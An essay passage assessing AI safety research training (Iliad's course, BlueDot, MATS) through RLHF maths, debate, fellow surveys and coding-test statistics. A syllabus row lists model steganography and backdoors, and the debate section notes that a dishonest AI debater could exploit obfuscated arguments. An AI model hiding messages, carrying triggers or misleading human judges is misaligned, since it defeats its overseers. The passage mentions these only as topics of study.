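| World models | What it means for an agent to have a model of its surroundings, and how it can plan with one |
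| Debate | How people could judge AI systems more capable than themselves by having two of them argue |
| Steganography and backdoors | How a model could hide messages in ordinary text, or carry a hidden trigger |
| Worst-case interpretability | Whether anyone can prove that an explanation of a network is accurate |

A day on each of these can only be an introduction. Still, judging by the TEA laser comparison, much of this work seems to be the hardest kind to teach, because there is often no equivalent of testing whether the laser fires. In mathematics, students can instead check their own proof against a written solution.

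### One result, worked through

A short result in reward learning shows how far this check goes. It concerns reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common way of training chatbots. People compare pairs of replies, a program fits a score to their choices, and training pushes the chatbot towards replies with high scores. Iliad's students see that this gives the chatbot the right objective if people are "Boltzmann rational", meaning that they usually choose the better reply but make more mistakes when two replies are close in value.

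The simplest case takes only a few lines. Let *R*(*x*) be how much a rater values reply *x*, measured in suitable units. If she is Boltzmann rational, the probability that she picks *x* over *y* is

exp(*R*(*x*)) / ( exp(*R*(*x*)) + exp(*R*(*y*)) )

The probability that she picks *y* has the same denominator. When we divide one by the other, the denominators cancel, and the odds in favour of *x* are exp(*R*(*x*) − *R*(*y*)). Taking logarithms gives

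*R*(*x*) − *R*(*y*) = ln(odds in favour of *x*)

With enough comparisons, the program can estimate these odds to any precision, and from them work out every difference in value. It can't work out the absolute values, because adding 5 to all of them would leave her choices unchanged. But the best reply would still have the highest value, so training a chatbot on the fitted scores pushes it toward what she wants.

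Suppose someone picks *x* over *y* 80% of the time and *y* over *z* 60% of the time. The odds are 4 and 1.5, so *x* leads *y* by ln 4, or 1.39, and *y* leads *z* by ln 1.5, or 0.41. Then *x* leads *z* by about 1.79, which corresponds to odds of 6 to 1, so she should pick *x* over *z* about 86% of the time. A student who gets a different number can find her mistake by herself.

Now suppose the replies are computer programs and *x* contains a bug the rater can't see. She picks *x* 80% of the time because it looks tidy, so the calculation still gives it a lead of 1.39, even though she would rank it below *y* if she knew about the bug. The proof is still correct, but *R* no longer represents what she wants.

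More data wouldn't reveal this. If she picked *x* over *z* only 70% of the time, we could tell that she wasn't choosing as the formula requires. But a rater who consistently misses the same bug can pass that test, because her choices look exactly like those of someone who values *x* more highly.

Solving the problem therefore shows that a student can handle the model and knows which assumption the result depends on. It doesn't show that she would have questioned the assumption on her own, because Iliad's materials point it out. The materials then discuss how real people fall short of the ideal, for example when a task is too hard for them to evaluate. They end with assistance games, in which an AI tries to help someone while still learning what that person wants. Iliad calls this a controversial way to think about the whole alignment problem, so students at least learn that the framing is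 disputed.

### What came of the 2026 cohorts

There seem to be no public test results, before-and-after skill ratings or career figures for Iliad's April course or the later cohorts. In its write-up of the April course, Iliad reports that participants liked it overall, recommend it to others and largely found it hard to match elsewhere. Iliad also admits that the teaching wasn't consistently as good as it had hoped, and that some participants weren't convinced by the choice of topics. These are all reactions, which are the weakest kind of evidence about outcomes.

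One reader added the materials to the recommended reading list for Dovetail, another research fellowship, and reported that people there really liked them. So people who never attended the course are already using the materials.

Iliad treats the Intensive as one part of a researcher's training. Iliad's *Announcing* (2026) describes two programs, the Intensive for taught coursework and the three-month Iliad Fellowship for mentored research. Excellent performance in the Intensive can lead to a place on the Fellowship. This division looks sensible, and it could eventually produce useful evidence, because mentors could compare fellows who had taken the course with fellows who hadn't. But the comparison would need to account for selection. *Announcing* says Iliad selects applicants for all its autumn programs on estimated mathematical strength, and the Intensive students who go on to the Fellowship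 will be the strongest of an already strong group.

### Following, reproducing and judging

The two courses together suggest that a person can understand an idea in at least three ways, which the agenda called debate illustrates. Suppose an AI claims to have done a calculation of a million steps, and a second AI says the answer is wrong. A human judge can't check a million steps, so the judge asks the first AI for its result at the halfway point, and the second AI says whether the first error comes before or after it. They repeat this with the half that contains the error. Since 2^20 is just over a million, after 20 rounds only one step is left, which the judge can check.

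A reader who follows this argument agrees with each sentence as she reads it. To reproduce it, she would have to close the page, explain why there are 20 rounds, and work out that a billion steps would need 30. To judge the framing, she would have to ask whether the setup matches the problem it is supposed to solve. This setup requires the second AI to identify which half contains the error. In a calculation, it can rerun the steps and compare. In a long argument about whether a drug is safe, it may detect that the conclusion is wrong without being able to find the faulty step, and a dishonest opponent could exploit that.

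Researchers call these obfuscated arguments. The Iliad materials cover them, along with a newer version of debate that tries to address them. The original proof is still correct, but it applies to ideal debaters, and real ones have limited computing power.

BlueDot's interviews tested something close to the ability to follow a technique, because participants had to recall its gist. Iliad's exercises go further and require students to reproduce and extend proofs. Neither course has published a separate measure of how well people judge framings, though BlueDot's project scores may partly reflect how well participants chose a question.

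Readers can often repair a faulty exercise without its author. *Singular Learning Theory Exercises*, a separate problem set on one of the agendas that Iliad teaches, once described the sine function as a diffeomorphism (a smooth map with a smooth inverse) between (−π, π) and (−1, 1). A reader noticed that sine takes the same value at more than one point in that range, so it has no inverse there, and suggested (−π/2, π/2) instead. Anyone who knows the definition can confirm the correction in a minute. Small errors of this kind needn't stop somebody who is restarting an agenda from old papers.

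A disagreement about Iliad's own materials was harder to settle. They present an old argument about an agent that prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. Someone could charge it a penny for each swap to an option it prefers, and after three swaps it would have its original option and three fewer pennies. The argument's conclusion is that an agent that reliably avoids such traps must behave as if it had consistent preferences that could be represented by a utility function, which gives every outcome a single score. A reader who had published an argument against this conclusion was surprised to see it repeated without mention of the objection.

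One gap in the argument concerns options that an agent hasn't ranked. Suppose Ana can't decide between a job in Leeds and a job in Lisbon, and another £100 a year in Leeds wouldn't settle it. She still prefers Leeds with the £100 to Leeds without it. Giving each job a single score can't capture these preferences, because Lisbon would have to score the same as both versions of the Leeds job, and she prefers one of those to the other. Someone could try to move her from the better-paid Leeds job to Lisbon and then to the worse-paid Leeds job, but she can avoid that loss by never accepting a job that is worse than one she has already given up.

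Another commenter agreed that the reader's objection was true and important, but thought it missed why people find the argument convincing. The commenter's point was that for many real tasks, the measure of success already ranks every outcome, as profit does, and they wanted examples of agents without such a ranking doing well at those tasks. The disagreement had moved from whether a proof was valid to which assumptions fit the AI systems people will actually build, a question that a solution sheet can't settle.

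### Can exercises train judgment?

Ana's case also suggests an argument for exercises. A student who has only learned the penny argument could easily miss the gap, because the argument works for agents whose preferences run in a circle. If she tried to prove the general conclusion, she would get stuck until she assumed that the agent ranks every pair of options, and she would then know which assumption to question. Iliad's students do something similar on the day about idealised agency, when they study which axioms allow a utility function to represent someone's preferences and what happens if they drop one.

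Exercises can also ask students to criticise a definition. Levine describes a good candidate from game theory, in which two programs play a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma and can read each other's source code before choosing. Each program does better by betraying the other, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both betray. CliqueBot cooperates only with programs whose code is identical to its own, so no program can betray it while it cooperates. A teacher could ask students what is wrong with CliqueBot as a model of a cooperative agent.

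CliqueBot doesn't cooperate with a program that behaves identically but has an extra space in its code. A student who finds this has shown some conceptual judgment, and a marker can verify her counterexample even if it isn't on the answer sheet. She could then try to repair the definition. One repair is FairBot, which cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it. Two FairBots cooperate, which is surprising because each one's cooperation seems to depend on first proving the other's. Differences in the spacing of their code don't change this.

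This seems to me a strong reply up to a point.

 

Students can tell that the definition in the CliqueBot question is faulty because they are asked what is wrong with it. In research, they would have to notice the fault without that hint. Teachers could weaken the hint by mixing sound definitions with faulty ones and asking students which are which.

Other cases have no agreed answer. Levine mentions a rival to FairBot in which each program runs the other's code instead of looking for a proof about what it will do, and some researchers think this approach is more robust. A student could defend either choice well or badly, so a teacher would need some conceptual judgment to assess her reasons.

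In BlueDot's courses, Jones found that discussions seemed more productive when facilitators asked how to improve a proposal than when they asked only why it might fail. This makes sense because almost any proposal might not work in practice, whereas suggesting an improvement requires identifying a specific flaw. BlueDot also had participants vote on controversial statements, but those in the trial groups agreed too much for a lively discussion. Jones thought that the discussions trained critical thinking only indirectly, and that deliberate practice, meaning repeated work on a specific weakness, could help a lot.

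Iliad could test this fairly easily. It could give students an unfamiliar definition on the first day and another on the last, ask them to find and repair any faults, and have two researchers mark the answers without knowing which day each answer came from. The biologists who scored research proposals for Feldon and colleagues agreed closely with each other, so this kind of marking can work. If two alignment researchers couldn't agree on which repairs were good, that would also be useful to know before anyone wrote more exercises.

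## MATS: what fellows and mentors report

Exercises can train people to find the fault in a definition, but few of the decisions a researcher makes look like an exercise. In a mentor-matched fellowship such as MATS, newcomers can instead learn by working for someone who already makes those decisions. MATS has grown from 63 fellows in winter 2023-24 to about 120 places in summer 2026. The *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective*, which covers the fifth cohort, is still the fullest skill-by-skill account of what fellows think they learned.

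### How a stream works

A stream is the group of fellows who work under one mentor or team of mentors. MATS first chooses the mentors, considering how much their research might reduce catastrophic risk from AI, what trusted experts think of it, and whether it is worth exploring even if it may come to nothing. It then gives each mentor a number of places, and the mentors pick their own fellows, because MATS thinks they are the best judges of who could contribute to their projects. That winter, 429 people applied, and acceptance rates ranged from 2.6% with one mentor to 33% with another.

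A fellow who joins an interpretability stream has therefore accepted other people's judgment that interpretability deserves ten weeks of a capable person's time. Her mentor usually influences her research question as well. The most common arrangement that winter was for mentors to "shape" the project. The mentor's opinion also counts when she wants to continue in the program, and perhaps when she applies for a grant.

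Mentors have most of this influence through a small number of conversations. Fellows reported that their mentors spent a median of two hours a week communicating with them, and an average of three. The median comes to 20 hours over the ten-week main program.

Research managers fill some of the remaining time. In earlier cohorts, MATS offered coaching to fellows who asked for it, and the coaches didn't usually talk to the mentors. Under the newer system, a research manager meets each fellow in a stream every week, asks how the research is going and what is holding it up, and passes a summary to the mentor. Some fellows need a research manager because they don't want to admit problems to a mentor who is also evaluating them. The median fellow thought research management helped her get 10% more done.

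One mentor said that the research manager had given the projects a structure that the mentor lacked the ability or time to provide. Such help keeps a project running but doesn't necessarily teach the fellow to run the next one herself. A reader of the retrospective suggested that fellows gradually take over writing the reports to their mentors, since managing a mentor is an important skill. A staff member agreed that the skill was important but was reluctant to spend much time on it while fellows were rushing to finish their research.

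Every fellow had to submit a research plan halfway through and gave a ten-minute talk at the end. MATS accepted 36 of the 50 fellows who applied for the extension phase, which ran from April to July, mostly in London. Mentors met their fellows less often during this phase, and fellows had to direct more of their own research, so it is the closest MATS comes to testing whether skills transfer. However, the retrospective's skill ratings all predate it.

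### Four gains of about the same size

MATS says it selects and develops fellows for depth, breadth and taste. Depth is technical command of one field, and breadth is familiarity with the rest of alignment research. MATS also asks about theory of change, an account of how a piece of research would reduce the danger from AI. Fellows rated themselves out of ten at the beginning and end of the program, and mentors rated them once, about halfway through.

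| Skill | What fellows rated | Average gain | Mentors' average rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depth | Technical skill in their own research direction | +1.53 | 7.4 |
| Breadth | Understanding of the major organisations' agendas | +1.93 | 6.9 |
| Taste | Ability to iterate independently on a research direction | +1.35 | 7.2 |
| Theory of change | Models of AI risk, and ability to make plans based on them | +1.25 | 7.0 |

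Taste is 0.18 of a point behind technical depth, which is close to no difference. We might expect taste to be well ahead if mentors were much better at passing it on than technique, or well behind if ten weeks were far too short to learn it.

But these figures probably couldn't show even a large difference, partly because of noise. The retrospective doesn't report how much the gains varied between fellows, but if the gap between a fellow's gain in depth and her gain in taste had a standard deviation of 2 points, the standard error for the 56 fellows who completed the final survey would be 2 / √56, or about 0.27. The 95% interval for the average gap would run from roughly −0.35 to 0.71, so either skill could have improved more.

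A larger sample wouldn't make the scales comparable, though. A fellow who goes from 6 to 7 in technical depth may have learned to use TransformerLens, a software library for interpretability. It isn't clear what going from 6 to 7 in taste would involve, or whether it would be a bigger achievement.

Fellows can also judge themselves by higher standards as they learn. A fellow might arrive with three project ideas and give herself a 7 for research taste. In the first week, her mentor explains why two of the ideas can't work and why nobody would care about the third. By the end of the program she can spot such problems herself, but she also knows how often her mentor notices ones she has missed, so she gives herself another 7. The survey then records no gain, although she has learned what the fellowship was supposed to teach her.

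Some fellows' self-ratings went down. MATS suggests that they may have discovered they understood less than they had thought, or may just have answered differently on a different day, since they couldn't see their first answers. I expect fellows to overestimate their taste more than their technical skill at first, because feedback on taste is so slow.

The survey question was also narrower than MATS's definition of taste, which includes deciding which questions to investigate and when to abandon a line of research. The survey asked how well fellows could iterate on a direction, with examples such as updating a proposal, noticing confusion and getting out of an unproductive direction. A fellow whose mentor had assigned her topic could improve a lot at all of these and still have no idea how to find one. The question barely covers problem selection and covers only a little of conceptual judgment,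 the two skills we most want to know about.

Fellows may also have had less room to improve in technique. ARENA's participants reported larger gains in interpretability, but many of them were new to the subject. MATS tells applicants that its ideal candidate has done technical research at postgraduate level, though some mentors may accept engineering experience instead. Ten more weeks of practice would add less for people with that background, so a gain of 1.53 could reflect either a very good technical education or a mediocre one.

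Nor do we know what fellows would have learned elsewhere. When MATS asked what they would have done that winter without the program, 24% mentioned independent alignment research without a mentor and 13% mentioned alignment research with one. People who spend ten weeks on research of their own presumably improve at iterating on it, and they may improve faster when no one is available to tell them that they've gone wrong. (They may also spend all ten weeks going wrong.)

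### What the graders and mentors saw

The research plans are better evidence than the self-ratings in one respect, because other people marked them. Each fellow described the threat that motivated the work, explained how the research would help with it, and set out a project. Ten MATS alumni marked the plans with a rubric. The median score was 76 out of 100, and the medians for the three parts were 15 out of 20, 32 out of 40 and 32 out of 40.

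So the typical fellow could write a respectable research plan by the middle of the program, but it's much less clear that she could have come up with one on her own. She had probably discussed the project with her mentor for weeks, and MATS had run a workshop and office hours on how to write the plan. Each fellow also wrote only one plan, so there was no earlier version to compare it with, unlike in Feldon and colleagues' study of biology students.

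MATS designed the plan around the application form of the Long-Term Future Fund, which funds many alignment projects, and one of the fund's grantmakers held a workshop on how the fund makes decisions. At the start, 69% of fellows felt unconfident about submitting a grant proposal, and by the end 82% felt confident. The fund accepted 30 of the 42 fellows who applied for money to continue.

That is an impressive record, and it includes an outside opinion on whether the projects were worth doing. But people can largely learn to write for a known funder from a template and some examples, as BlueDot's participants did with their project proposals. The fund was also judging projects that experienced mentors had helped to shape, so a proposal for whatever a fellow planned to do next would have been better evidence of her own taste.

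The final talks scored higher, at 86 out of 100, but the audience that scored them included other fellows. A good talk mostly shows that the speaker can explain what she did.

Mentors had seen more of their fellows' work than any grader had. They rated fellows' taste at 7.2 on average, between their ratings for depth and breadth, and tended to rate fellows more highly than the fellows rated themselves. Mentors gave these ratings only once, so it is impossible to tell how much of that taste fellows already had when they arrived. All four average ratings fall within half a point of each other, which raises the question of how well mentors distinguish the skills. Ratings from later cohorts help answer that question.

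The mentors' forecasts separate the fellows more clearly. MATS asked mentors what each fellow could achieve within a year if she wanted to. Of the 56 fellows assessed, mentors thought 43 could publish a first-author paper at a top conference, 23 could get a job offer from an AI company's safety team, and nine could found a new research organisation. Mentors apparently thought most fellows could carry a good project through to publication. They were much more doubtful that fellows could found an organisation, which would require deciding, with nobody above them, what several people should work on. Founding an organisation also takes money, managerial ability and a willingness to do a lot of paperwork, so doubts about fellows' taste can't fully explain the low number.

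### What alumni credit

In the first half of 2024, MATS surveyed alumni of its first four programs, and 72 of them (46%) replied. Of those who replied, 49% were working or interning on alignment or on controlling AI systems, and another 29% were doing alignment research independently.

Alumni who have left the field may be less inclined to answer a survey about it. If the 72 respondents were 46% of alumni, there were about 157 alumni in total, and about 56 of the respondents were doing alignment work. The true share of alumni doing such work would be 36% if none of the non-respondents were doing it and 90% if all of them were. It is probably in the upper half of that range, but the survey can't establish this.

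Of the people who answered, 68% had published alignment research during or after MATS, most often as a post on the forum LessWrong. 78% said their publication would "possibly" or "probably" not have happened without the program, but only 8% said MATS had made it much better. In their own opinion, then, the program seems to have mattered more for whether they published than for how good the result was. We would expect this if MATS mainly gave people the time, money and company to do research they were nearly ready to do anyway.

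MATS also asked how the program had helped alumni in job applications. Research or technical skill was the most common answer, at 49%, compared with 38% for career capital that employers could easily recognise.

A later survey, which received 123 replies in the third quarter of 2025, gives a similar ranking. When alumni said how MATS had helped them, 32 mentioned increased research or technical skill, 30 a stronger résumé, 24 professional connections, 21 a reference from their mentor and 13 individual support from MATS staff. Skill ranks first in these results, but MATS concludes in its write-up that connections and credentials dominate and that alumni name skill less often.

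The conclusion may come from adding up the 75 mentions of résumés, connections and references. But 123 people gave 126 answers, so some alumni must have given more than one, and the same person could have named all three. The answers support the claim that many alumni value what MATS did for their careers, but not that they value it more than what they learned.

Both surveys offered "research" and "technical" skill as a single answer, which makes it hard to use them to compare fellowships with courses. Someone who had learned to train sparse autoencoders, an interpretability tool, would have chosen the same option as someone who had learned to recognise a hopeless project. MATS would learn more by splitting that answer in two in its next survey than by collecting another hundred replies to the current version.

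In the 2024 survey, one alum said the most valuable part had been "rapidly internalizing the world-models of experienced alignment researchers", mostly through mentorship. Another described getting a better picture of the field as "an osmosis process" that was hard to credit to anyone in particular, since it came from seminars, other fellows, mentors and people at parties. Both sound like ways of acquiring taste that would be hard to replace with a reading list.

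By contrast, the complaints suggest that fellows used MATS more to apply technical skills than to learn them. One fellow thought they would have improved more as an engineer by staying in a machine learning job, where the technical problems were harder. Another wished they had attended a year later, after gaining more machine learning skills at ARENA.

Peers seem to matter at least as much as mentors. In the 2024 survey, 72% called mentorship the most valuable part of MATS or a significant part of its value, and 82% said the same of the other fellows. In the winter 2023-24 cohort, 38% named mentorship as the single most valuable part, and half of the others named their peers. MATS found that the less helpful mentors generally had little time or little mentoring experience. If a mentor is available for only two hours a week, a fellow will take most of her half-formed ideas to other fellows.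 The biologists in Feldon and Litson's study also seemed to benefit from people only slightly ahead of them.

The 2025 survey allows a rough check on the mentors' forecasts. Ten respondents had last taken part in the winter 2023-24 program or its extension, and seven of them had a paper at a top conference, close to the 77% whom mentors had thought capable of one. But these are ten people out of 63, they chose to reply, and they had had about a year and a half to publish. The survey also seems, from its categories, to count papers on which the fellow wasn't the first author.

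I would ignore the survey's employment figures. MATS reports that, of the 18 alumni in the most recent group, 94% worked at an AI safety organisation and 100% at a frontier AI company. Unless those categories overlap almost completely, the answers were miscoded.

### Can taste wait for the job?

Ryan Kidd, MATS's co-executive director, has long defended the importance of mentorship. He once wrote that producing a researcher often takes an apprenticeship that includes "illegible knowledge transfer" from a small group of mentors. In late 2025, he described a different priority among the mentors themselves, in a discussion of his post *AI safety undervalues founders* where a critic claimed that the quality of MATS fellows had been falling for several cohorts.

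Kidd replied that more and more mentors mainly wanted people who could execute research, generally in machine learning, and cared less whether they knew the strategic debates about AI. He considered this a good thing. He added that most of the technical mentors the critic admired seemed to think people could learn strategy and research taste on the job.

This is a director's impression of what mentors think, and he didn't cite a survey of them. But it's a reasonable position. A mentor with ten weeks to finish a project can immediately put a fellow who writes good code to work, and can supply the judgment herself. A fellow who stays in the field will have years to develop judgment, so it would be odd to demand it at the start.

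The critic, who hires for Lightcone Infrastructure, the organisation behind LessWrong, agreed that people can often learn taste on the job. His objection was partly about motivation. He was very pessimistic about recruiting people who don't seem to care much about the risk of an AI catastrophe, and he claimed that about half of recent fellows couldn't explain why AI might cause one. Kidd thought this claim was false. Someone who had attended the fourth and eighth programs thought it was somewhat true, but that most fellows were very concerned.

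His other objection bears more directly on taste. He didn't think that being good at research generally gives someone good strategic judgment, and said that most of the MATS mentors whose research he admired don't necessarily know what is most important for the field. An apprentice to one of them might learn to pick excellent problems within an agenda without learning to tell whether the agenda is worth pursuing. For example, a skilled interpretability researcher can show her fellow which of five experiments on a neural network to run, but she may never tell the fellow to stop studying that kind of network, even when that would be the right advice.

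The critic also thought it a serious problem that almost nobody on the MATS staff does the kind of research the program is meant to cultivate, which makes it harder for them to direct the program. This is less worrying if mentors do most of the teaching, but the staff choose the mentors.

A mentor in the same discussion blamed incentives. When he looked at the posters at the end of a recent program, most projects seemed to him to be fairly shallow investigations. He argued that even if a mentor wants fellows to spend their time thinking, a fellow's career benefits most from a project that other people can easily recognise as an achievement. For his latest stream, he chose people who would be happy to sit and think for the whole program without much pressure to produce anything.

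The retrospective gives some support to this explanation. At the end of the winter program, more than 60% of fellows saw their publication record as an obstacle to a career in AI safety. A sensible fellow with ten weeks to improve that record picks a project that will probably work. She learns to choose a low-risk project quickly, which is part of problem selection, but she gets no practice in deciding whether a risky project is worth six months of work.

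When MATS interviewed employers and funders, it found that organisations mostly wanted "Iterators", who can rapidly run experiments on an established agenda. But most of the technical organisations expected "Connectors", who create new agendas, to become more valuable within two years as AI takes over more of the routine experimental work. Kidd predicted a similar change in what mentors would look for. If these predictions are right, junior researchers could have much less time to develop research taste while making themselves useful by writing code.

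I think Kidd's position is right about most fellows but troubling for anyone who wants to restart an agenda. Learning on the job works if senior colleagues notice when a junior one is about to waste a year, and the newcomer with the pile of abandoned papers has no such colleagues. The more that programs rely on later employers to teach taste, the less we can learn from their alumni's careers about what would survive if those employers disappeared.

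### Students of future prizewinners

MATS can't tell whether good mentors make good researchers or merely attract them, because mentors choose their fellows. Academic science has the same problem, and *Mentorship and protégé success in STEM fields* (Ma, Mukherjee and Uzzi, 2020) presents a way to reduce it. The study uses academic family trees of nearly 40,000 scientists who published in biomedicine, chemistry, mathematics or physics between 1960 and 2017.

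They first grouped mentors who had similar records and reputations, and whose students had similar prospects. One mentor in each group later won a scientific prize. They then looked at students the prizewinner had trained before winning. These students couldn't have chosen their mentor because of the prize, but they could have learned from whatever ability eventually won it. Their careers can be compared with those of students whose mentors had looked just as good at the time.

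The students of future prizewinners were two to four times as likely to win a prize, enter the National Academy of Sciences or become stars of their field by the study's measure. They were also more likely to pioneer their own research topics.

The matching isn't as good as random assignment, because the best students in a department may hear which professor is brilliant long before a prize committee does, and no publication record would reveal this. Mentors who win prizes also gain influence and can nominate their former students for prizes and academies, which could explain some of the gap in honours even if the students learned nothing from them. It's harder to see how a nomination would cause somebody to pioneer a new topic, so that result seems to me the better evidence that mentors pass on something like taste.

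But a doctoral student has years with her mentor, while the median MATS fellow had about 20 hours. Perhaps more importantly, the most successful students in the study worked on original topics rather than their mentors' and wrote only a small fraction of their papers with those mentors. A MATS fellow usually spends the program on a question her mentor has shaped, and her best chance of a publication is a paper coauthored with that mentor. If mentorship works in alignment as it seems to in the older sciences, its effect on taste would show up in the first project a fellow chooses after leaving, which none of MATS's surveys covers.

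## Coding tests, research-taste tests and performance at MATS

MATS gives many of its applicants a coding test, and in 2026 it also gave some of them a test of research taste. It can therefore compare participants' scores from before the program with mentors' ratings during it, which isn't possible with the alumni surveys.

The comparison comes from MATS (2026), a set of 31 short analyses of five cohorts, dated 10 May 2026. It is unsigned and hosted on a website separate from MATS's own, and there is no sign that it was peer reviewed. Its author apparently had a lot of help from a language model, since the text contains stray notes about "project memory" and some passages still explain what each possible result would mean.

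The figures fit what MATS itself publishes. About 120 offers to some 2,200 applicants is 5.5%, which is within the 4–7% that MATS tells applicants it selects. MATS also confirms on its winter 2027 application page that it assesses research taste and technical implementation on its empirical track. But the page gives no results from either assessment, so it can't confirm what the analysis found.

The tables in MATS's *Did the 10.0 selection pipeline work?* are more trustworthy than the prose around them. According to the paper, a software bug had silently emptied the columns for mentors' rankings and coding scores, and the author caught it before starting. The summaries seem to have been checked less carefully, since a few contradict the tables they summarise.

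### Good coders get in

MATS's seventh, eighth and ninth cohorts took the same test from CodeSignal, a company that sells coding assessments to employers. The table, from MATS's *Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?*, compares their scores with two outcomes, admission and mentors' ratings. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen admitted applicant scored higher than a randomly chosen rejected one, so 0.5 is no better than a coin toss. The rank correlation measures how closely the order of fellows by coding score matches their order by mentors' ratings. It is 1 if the two orders match, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and around 0 if they are unrelated.

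| Cohort | Applicants (admitted) | Coding score and admission: AUC | Fellows with ratings | Coding score and mentors' ratings: rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seventh | 499 (60) | 0.709 | 57 | −0.106 |
| Eighth | 894 (72) | 0.703 | 70 | −0.184 |
| Ninth | 924 (117) | 0.783 | 71 | +0.022 |

Applicants who did well on the coding test were more likely to get in, but their mentors didn't rate them higher than the others. Weighting the three cohorts by size gives an overall correlation of about −0.09, with a 95% interval from roughly −0.23 to 0.05. The author advises MATS to drop the test or give it less weight.

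The admission figures may slightly overstate how well the test predicts admission. The analysis assigns a score of zero to anyone MATS caught cheating, so rejecting cheaters raises the AUC even if nobody prefers better coders.

Another result from the same set of analyses gives reason to doubt that coding skill matters little in alignment research. If it did matter little, ARENA would be spending five weeks on the wrong thing. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI jointly ran a MATS stream with its own five-hour engineering test, which 87 applicants completed. MATS's *Does our composite predict an external work-test score?* reports that their scores had a correlation of only 0.147 (interval −0.08 to 0.36) with their scores on MATS's coding test, by then a custom version. Both tests are meant to measure engineering skill, so either they are much less alike than they look, or people who have already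 passed several rounds of selection are a bad group in which to look for correlations.

### When everyone can code

The usual name for this second problem is range restriction. If MATS admits only good coders, the remaining differences in coding are small, and everything else that affects a fellow's work drowns them out. In the simplest case, where a program selects on the test score alone, the correlation among the people it admits is

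*r*′ = *u* × *r* / √(1 − *r*² + *u*² × *r*²)

where *r* is the correlation there would have been among all applicants, and *u* is the spread of scores among those admitted divided by the spread among applicants. Suppose coding has a correlation of 0.30 with later performance and admission halves the spread, so *u* is 0.5. The top of the fraction is 0.15 and the bottom is √(1 − 0.09 + 0.0225), or 0.966, which gives about 0.16. A cohort of 60 fellows would usually be too small to tell that from zero.

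Mentors' ratings are also noisy. Shen (2014) defends an estimate, based on 40 samples, that the reliability of one supervisor's rating of job performance is 0.52. Noise of that size multiplies a correlation by √0.52, so a true correlation of 0.30 would be measured as 0.22, or as 0.11 if selection also halved the spread.

But even 0.11 is above the top of the interval for the three MATS cohorts, and halving the spread is a severe case. *Selection and academic success of medical students in Hamburg, Germany* reports a *u* of 0.75 for one admission test at a German medical school, and *Predictive validity of admission tests and educational attainment on preclinical academic performance* reports values from 0.85 to 1.06 across school grades and two tests. The analysis of MATS doesn't give *u* for the coding test, but the AUCs allow a rough guess. If scores follow a bell curve and MATS admits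 about the top tenth on an overall impression that depends partly on coding, AUCs of 0.70 to 0.78 correspond to a *u* of around 0.9. That would lower 0.30 only to 0.27.

The formula can't turn a positive correlation negative, either. So if coding skill matters, something other than a narrow range of scores must be hiding its effect.

### The better coder with the worse rating

MATS doesn't select on coding alone. Suppose it scored applicants out of ten for coding and for judgment, and admitted everyone with a total of at least 14. Suppose also that research performance depends on both, with judgment counting twice as much. A fellow with 9 for coding and 5 for judgment would then score 19 for research, and a fellow with 5 for coding and 9 for judgment would score 23. The better coder would do worse research, even though improving at coding would help either fellow.

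Huber, Cohen and Staub (2022), in *A ’compensatory selection’ effect with standardized tests*, illustrate this with basketball. Height helps, but among 540 players in the 2018 NBA season they found no significant correlation between height and contribution to the team, even though heights ranged from 5 ft 9 to 7 ft 3. A short man reaches the NBA only if he is exceptional at nearly everything else, while a very tall one can get in mostly by being tall.

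This happens most easily when a program gives a test too much weight. In *Range restriction, admissions criteria, and correlation studies of standardized tests*, Small (2017) simulated students whose success in graduate school depended equally on a test score and research experience, and admitted the top 23%. When the admissions rule gave the test twice the weight of research experience, scores had no significant correlation with success among admitted students. Among the lower half of admitted students, the correlation was clearly negative.

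There are signs of something similar at MATS. Mentors rated domain skill, research execution, knowledge of AI safety, and mission alignment, which presumably means commitment to MATS's aims. Coding scores had almost no correlation with research execution (−0.09, −0.08 and −0.04 in the three cohorts). Their correlations with mission alignment were −0.29, −0.33 and −0.14, an average of about −0.25, with an interval from −0.38 to −0.11. The author describes the correlations for individual qualities as small and inconsistent, but the correlation with mission alignment was negative in all three cohorts. We would expect this pattern if MATS admitted some excellent coders despite doubts about their commitment, and some very committed people despite weaker coding. Alternatively, the best coders may be less committed on average among all applicants. MATS could check this by comparing applicants' coding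 scores with its reviewers' scores for their motivation.

Huber and colleagues conclude that if a program selects people using a useless test, those admitted with high scores should do worse than those admitted with low scores, because the test's only effect is to let in people who are weaker in other ways. In the simulations this happened even when the program rejected only 5% of applicants. A correlation of zero among those admitted would therefore be evidence that the test works. The MATS interval includes both zero and a moderately negative correlation, so it fits a useful test about as well as a useless one.

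Selection doesn't automatically explain away a disappointing result either. One study of physics students found that the GRE, a graduate admissions test, didn't predict who would finish a Ph.D. Weissman (2020), in *Do GRE scores help predict getting a physics Ph.D.?*, argued that the study had overlooked both kinds of selection effect. Miller, Zwickl and colleagues, in *Response to comment on “Typical physics Ph.D. admissions criteria limit access…”*, reran their analysis in ways meant to remove those effects and got much the same answer. Someone would have to do similar work for MATS to find out whether selection explains its results.

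Small argues that a strong correlation among admitted students suggests a criterion has had too little weight. By the same reasoning, a correlation near zero is a reason to ask whether the coding test has had too much. Dropping the test could do more harm than overweighting it. In one of Huber and colleagues' simulations of a valid test, giving it 30% too much weight made almost no difference to how many students finished, but ignoring it lowered the completion rate from 60% to 55%.

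Mentors' choices in 2026 also suggest caution about dropping the coding test. MATS used a special route to send mentors 14 applicants with strong coding scores, and mentors listed five of them as people they would take. They listed none of the 14 weakest applicants from the normal route. These numbers are tiny, and they show whom mentors wanted rather than who did well. But MATS has kept a three-to-five-hour coding assessment for winter 2027.

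For a course like ARENA, the most we can conclude is that, among people who already code well enough to get into MATS, stronger coding skills don't seem to impress mentors much. Data on admitted fellows can't show how much a newcomer who can't yet build an experiment would gain from learning to build one.

### Marking taste

In the research-taste test, a structured exercise called the nanobot scenario, applicants evaluate a hypothetical research direction. MATS used it for its tenth cohort, in summer 2026. Each stream on the empirical track could decide whether to require it, and 393 of the 791 applicants who had reached the mentors on that track took it.

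Applicants received a score and a grade. The outcome was whether at least one stream "ranked" them, meaning that it put them on its ordered list of people to take. These figures are from MATS's *Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?*:

| Grade | Applicants | Average score | Ranked by at least one stream |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exceeds expectations | 55 | 64.4 | 47% |
| Meets expectations | 173 | 53.2 | 28% |
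| Near expectations | 91 | 45.9 | 21% |
| Below expectations | 50 | 34.6 | 12% |
| Cheated | 24 | 64.2 | 12% |

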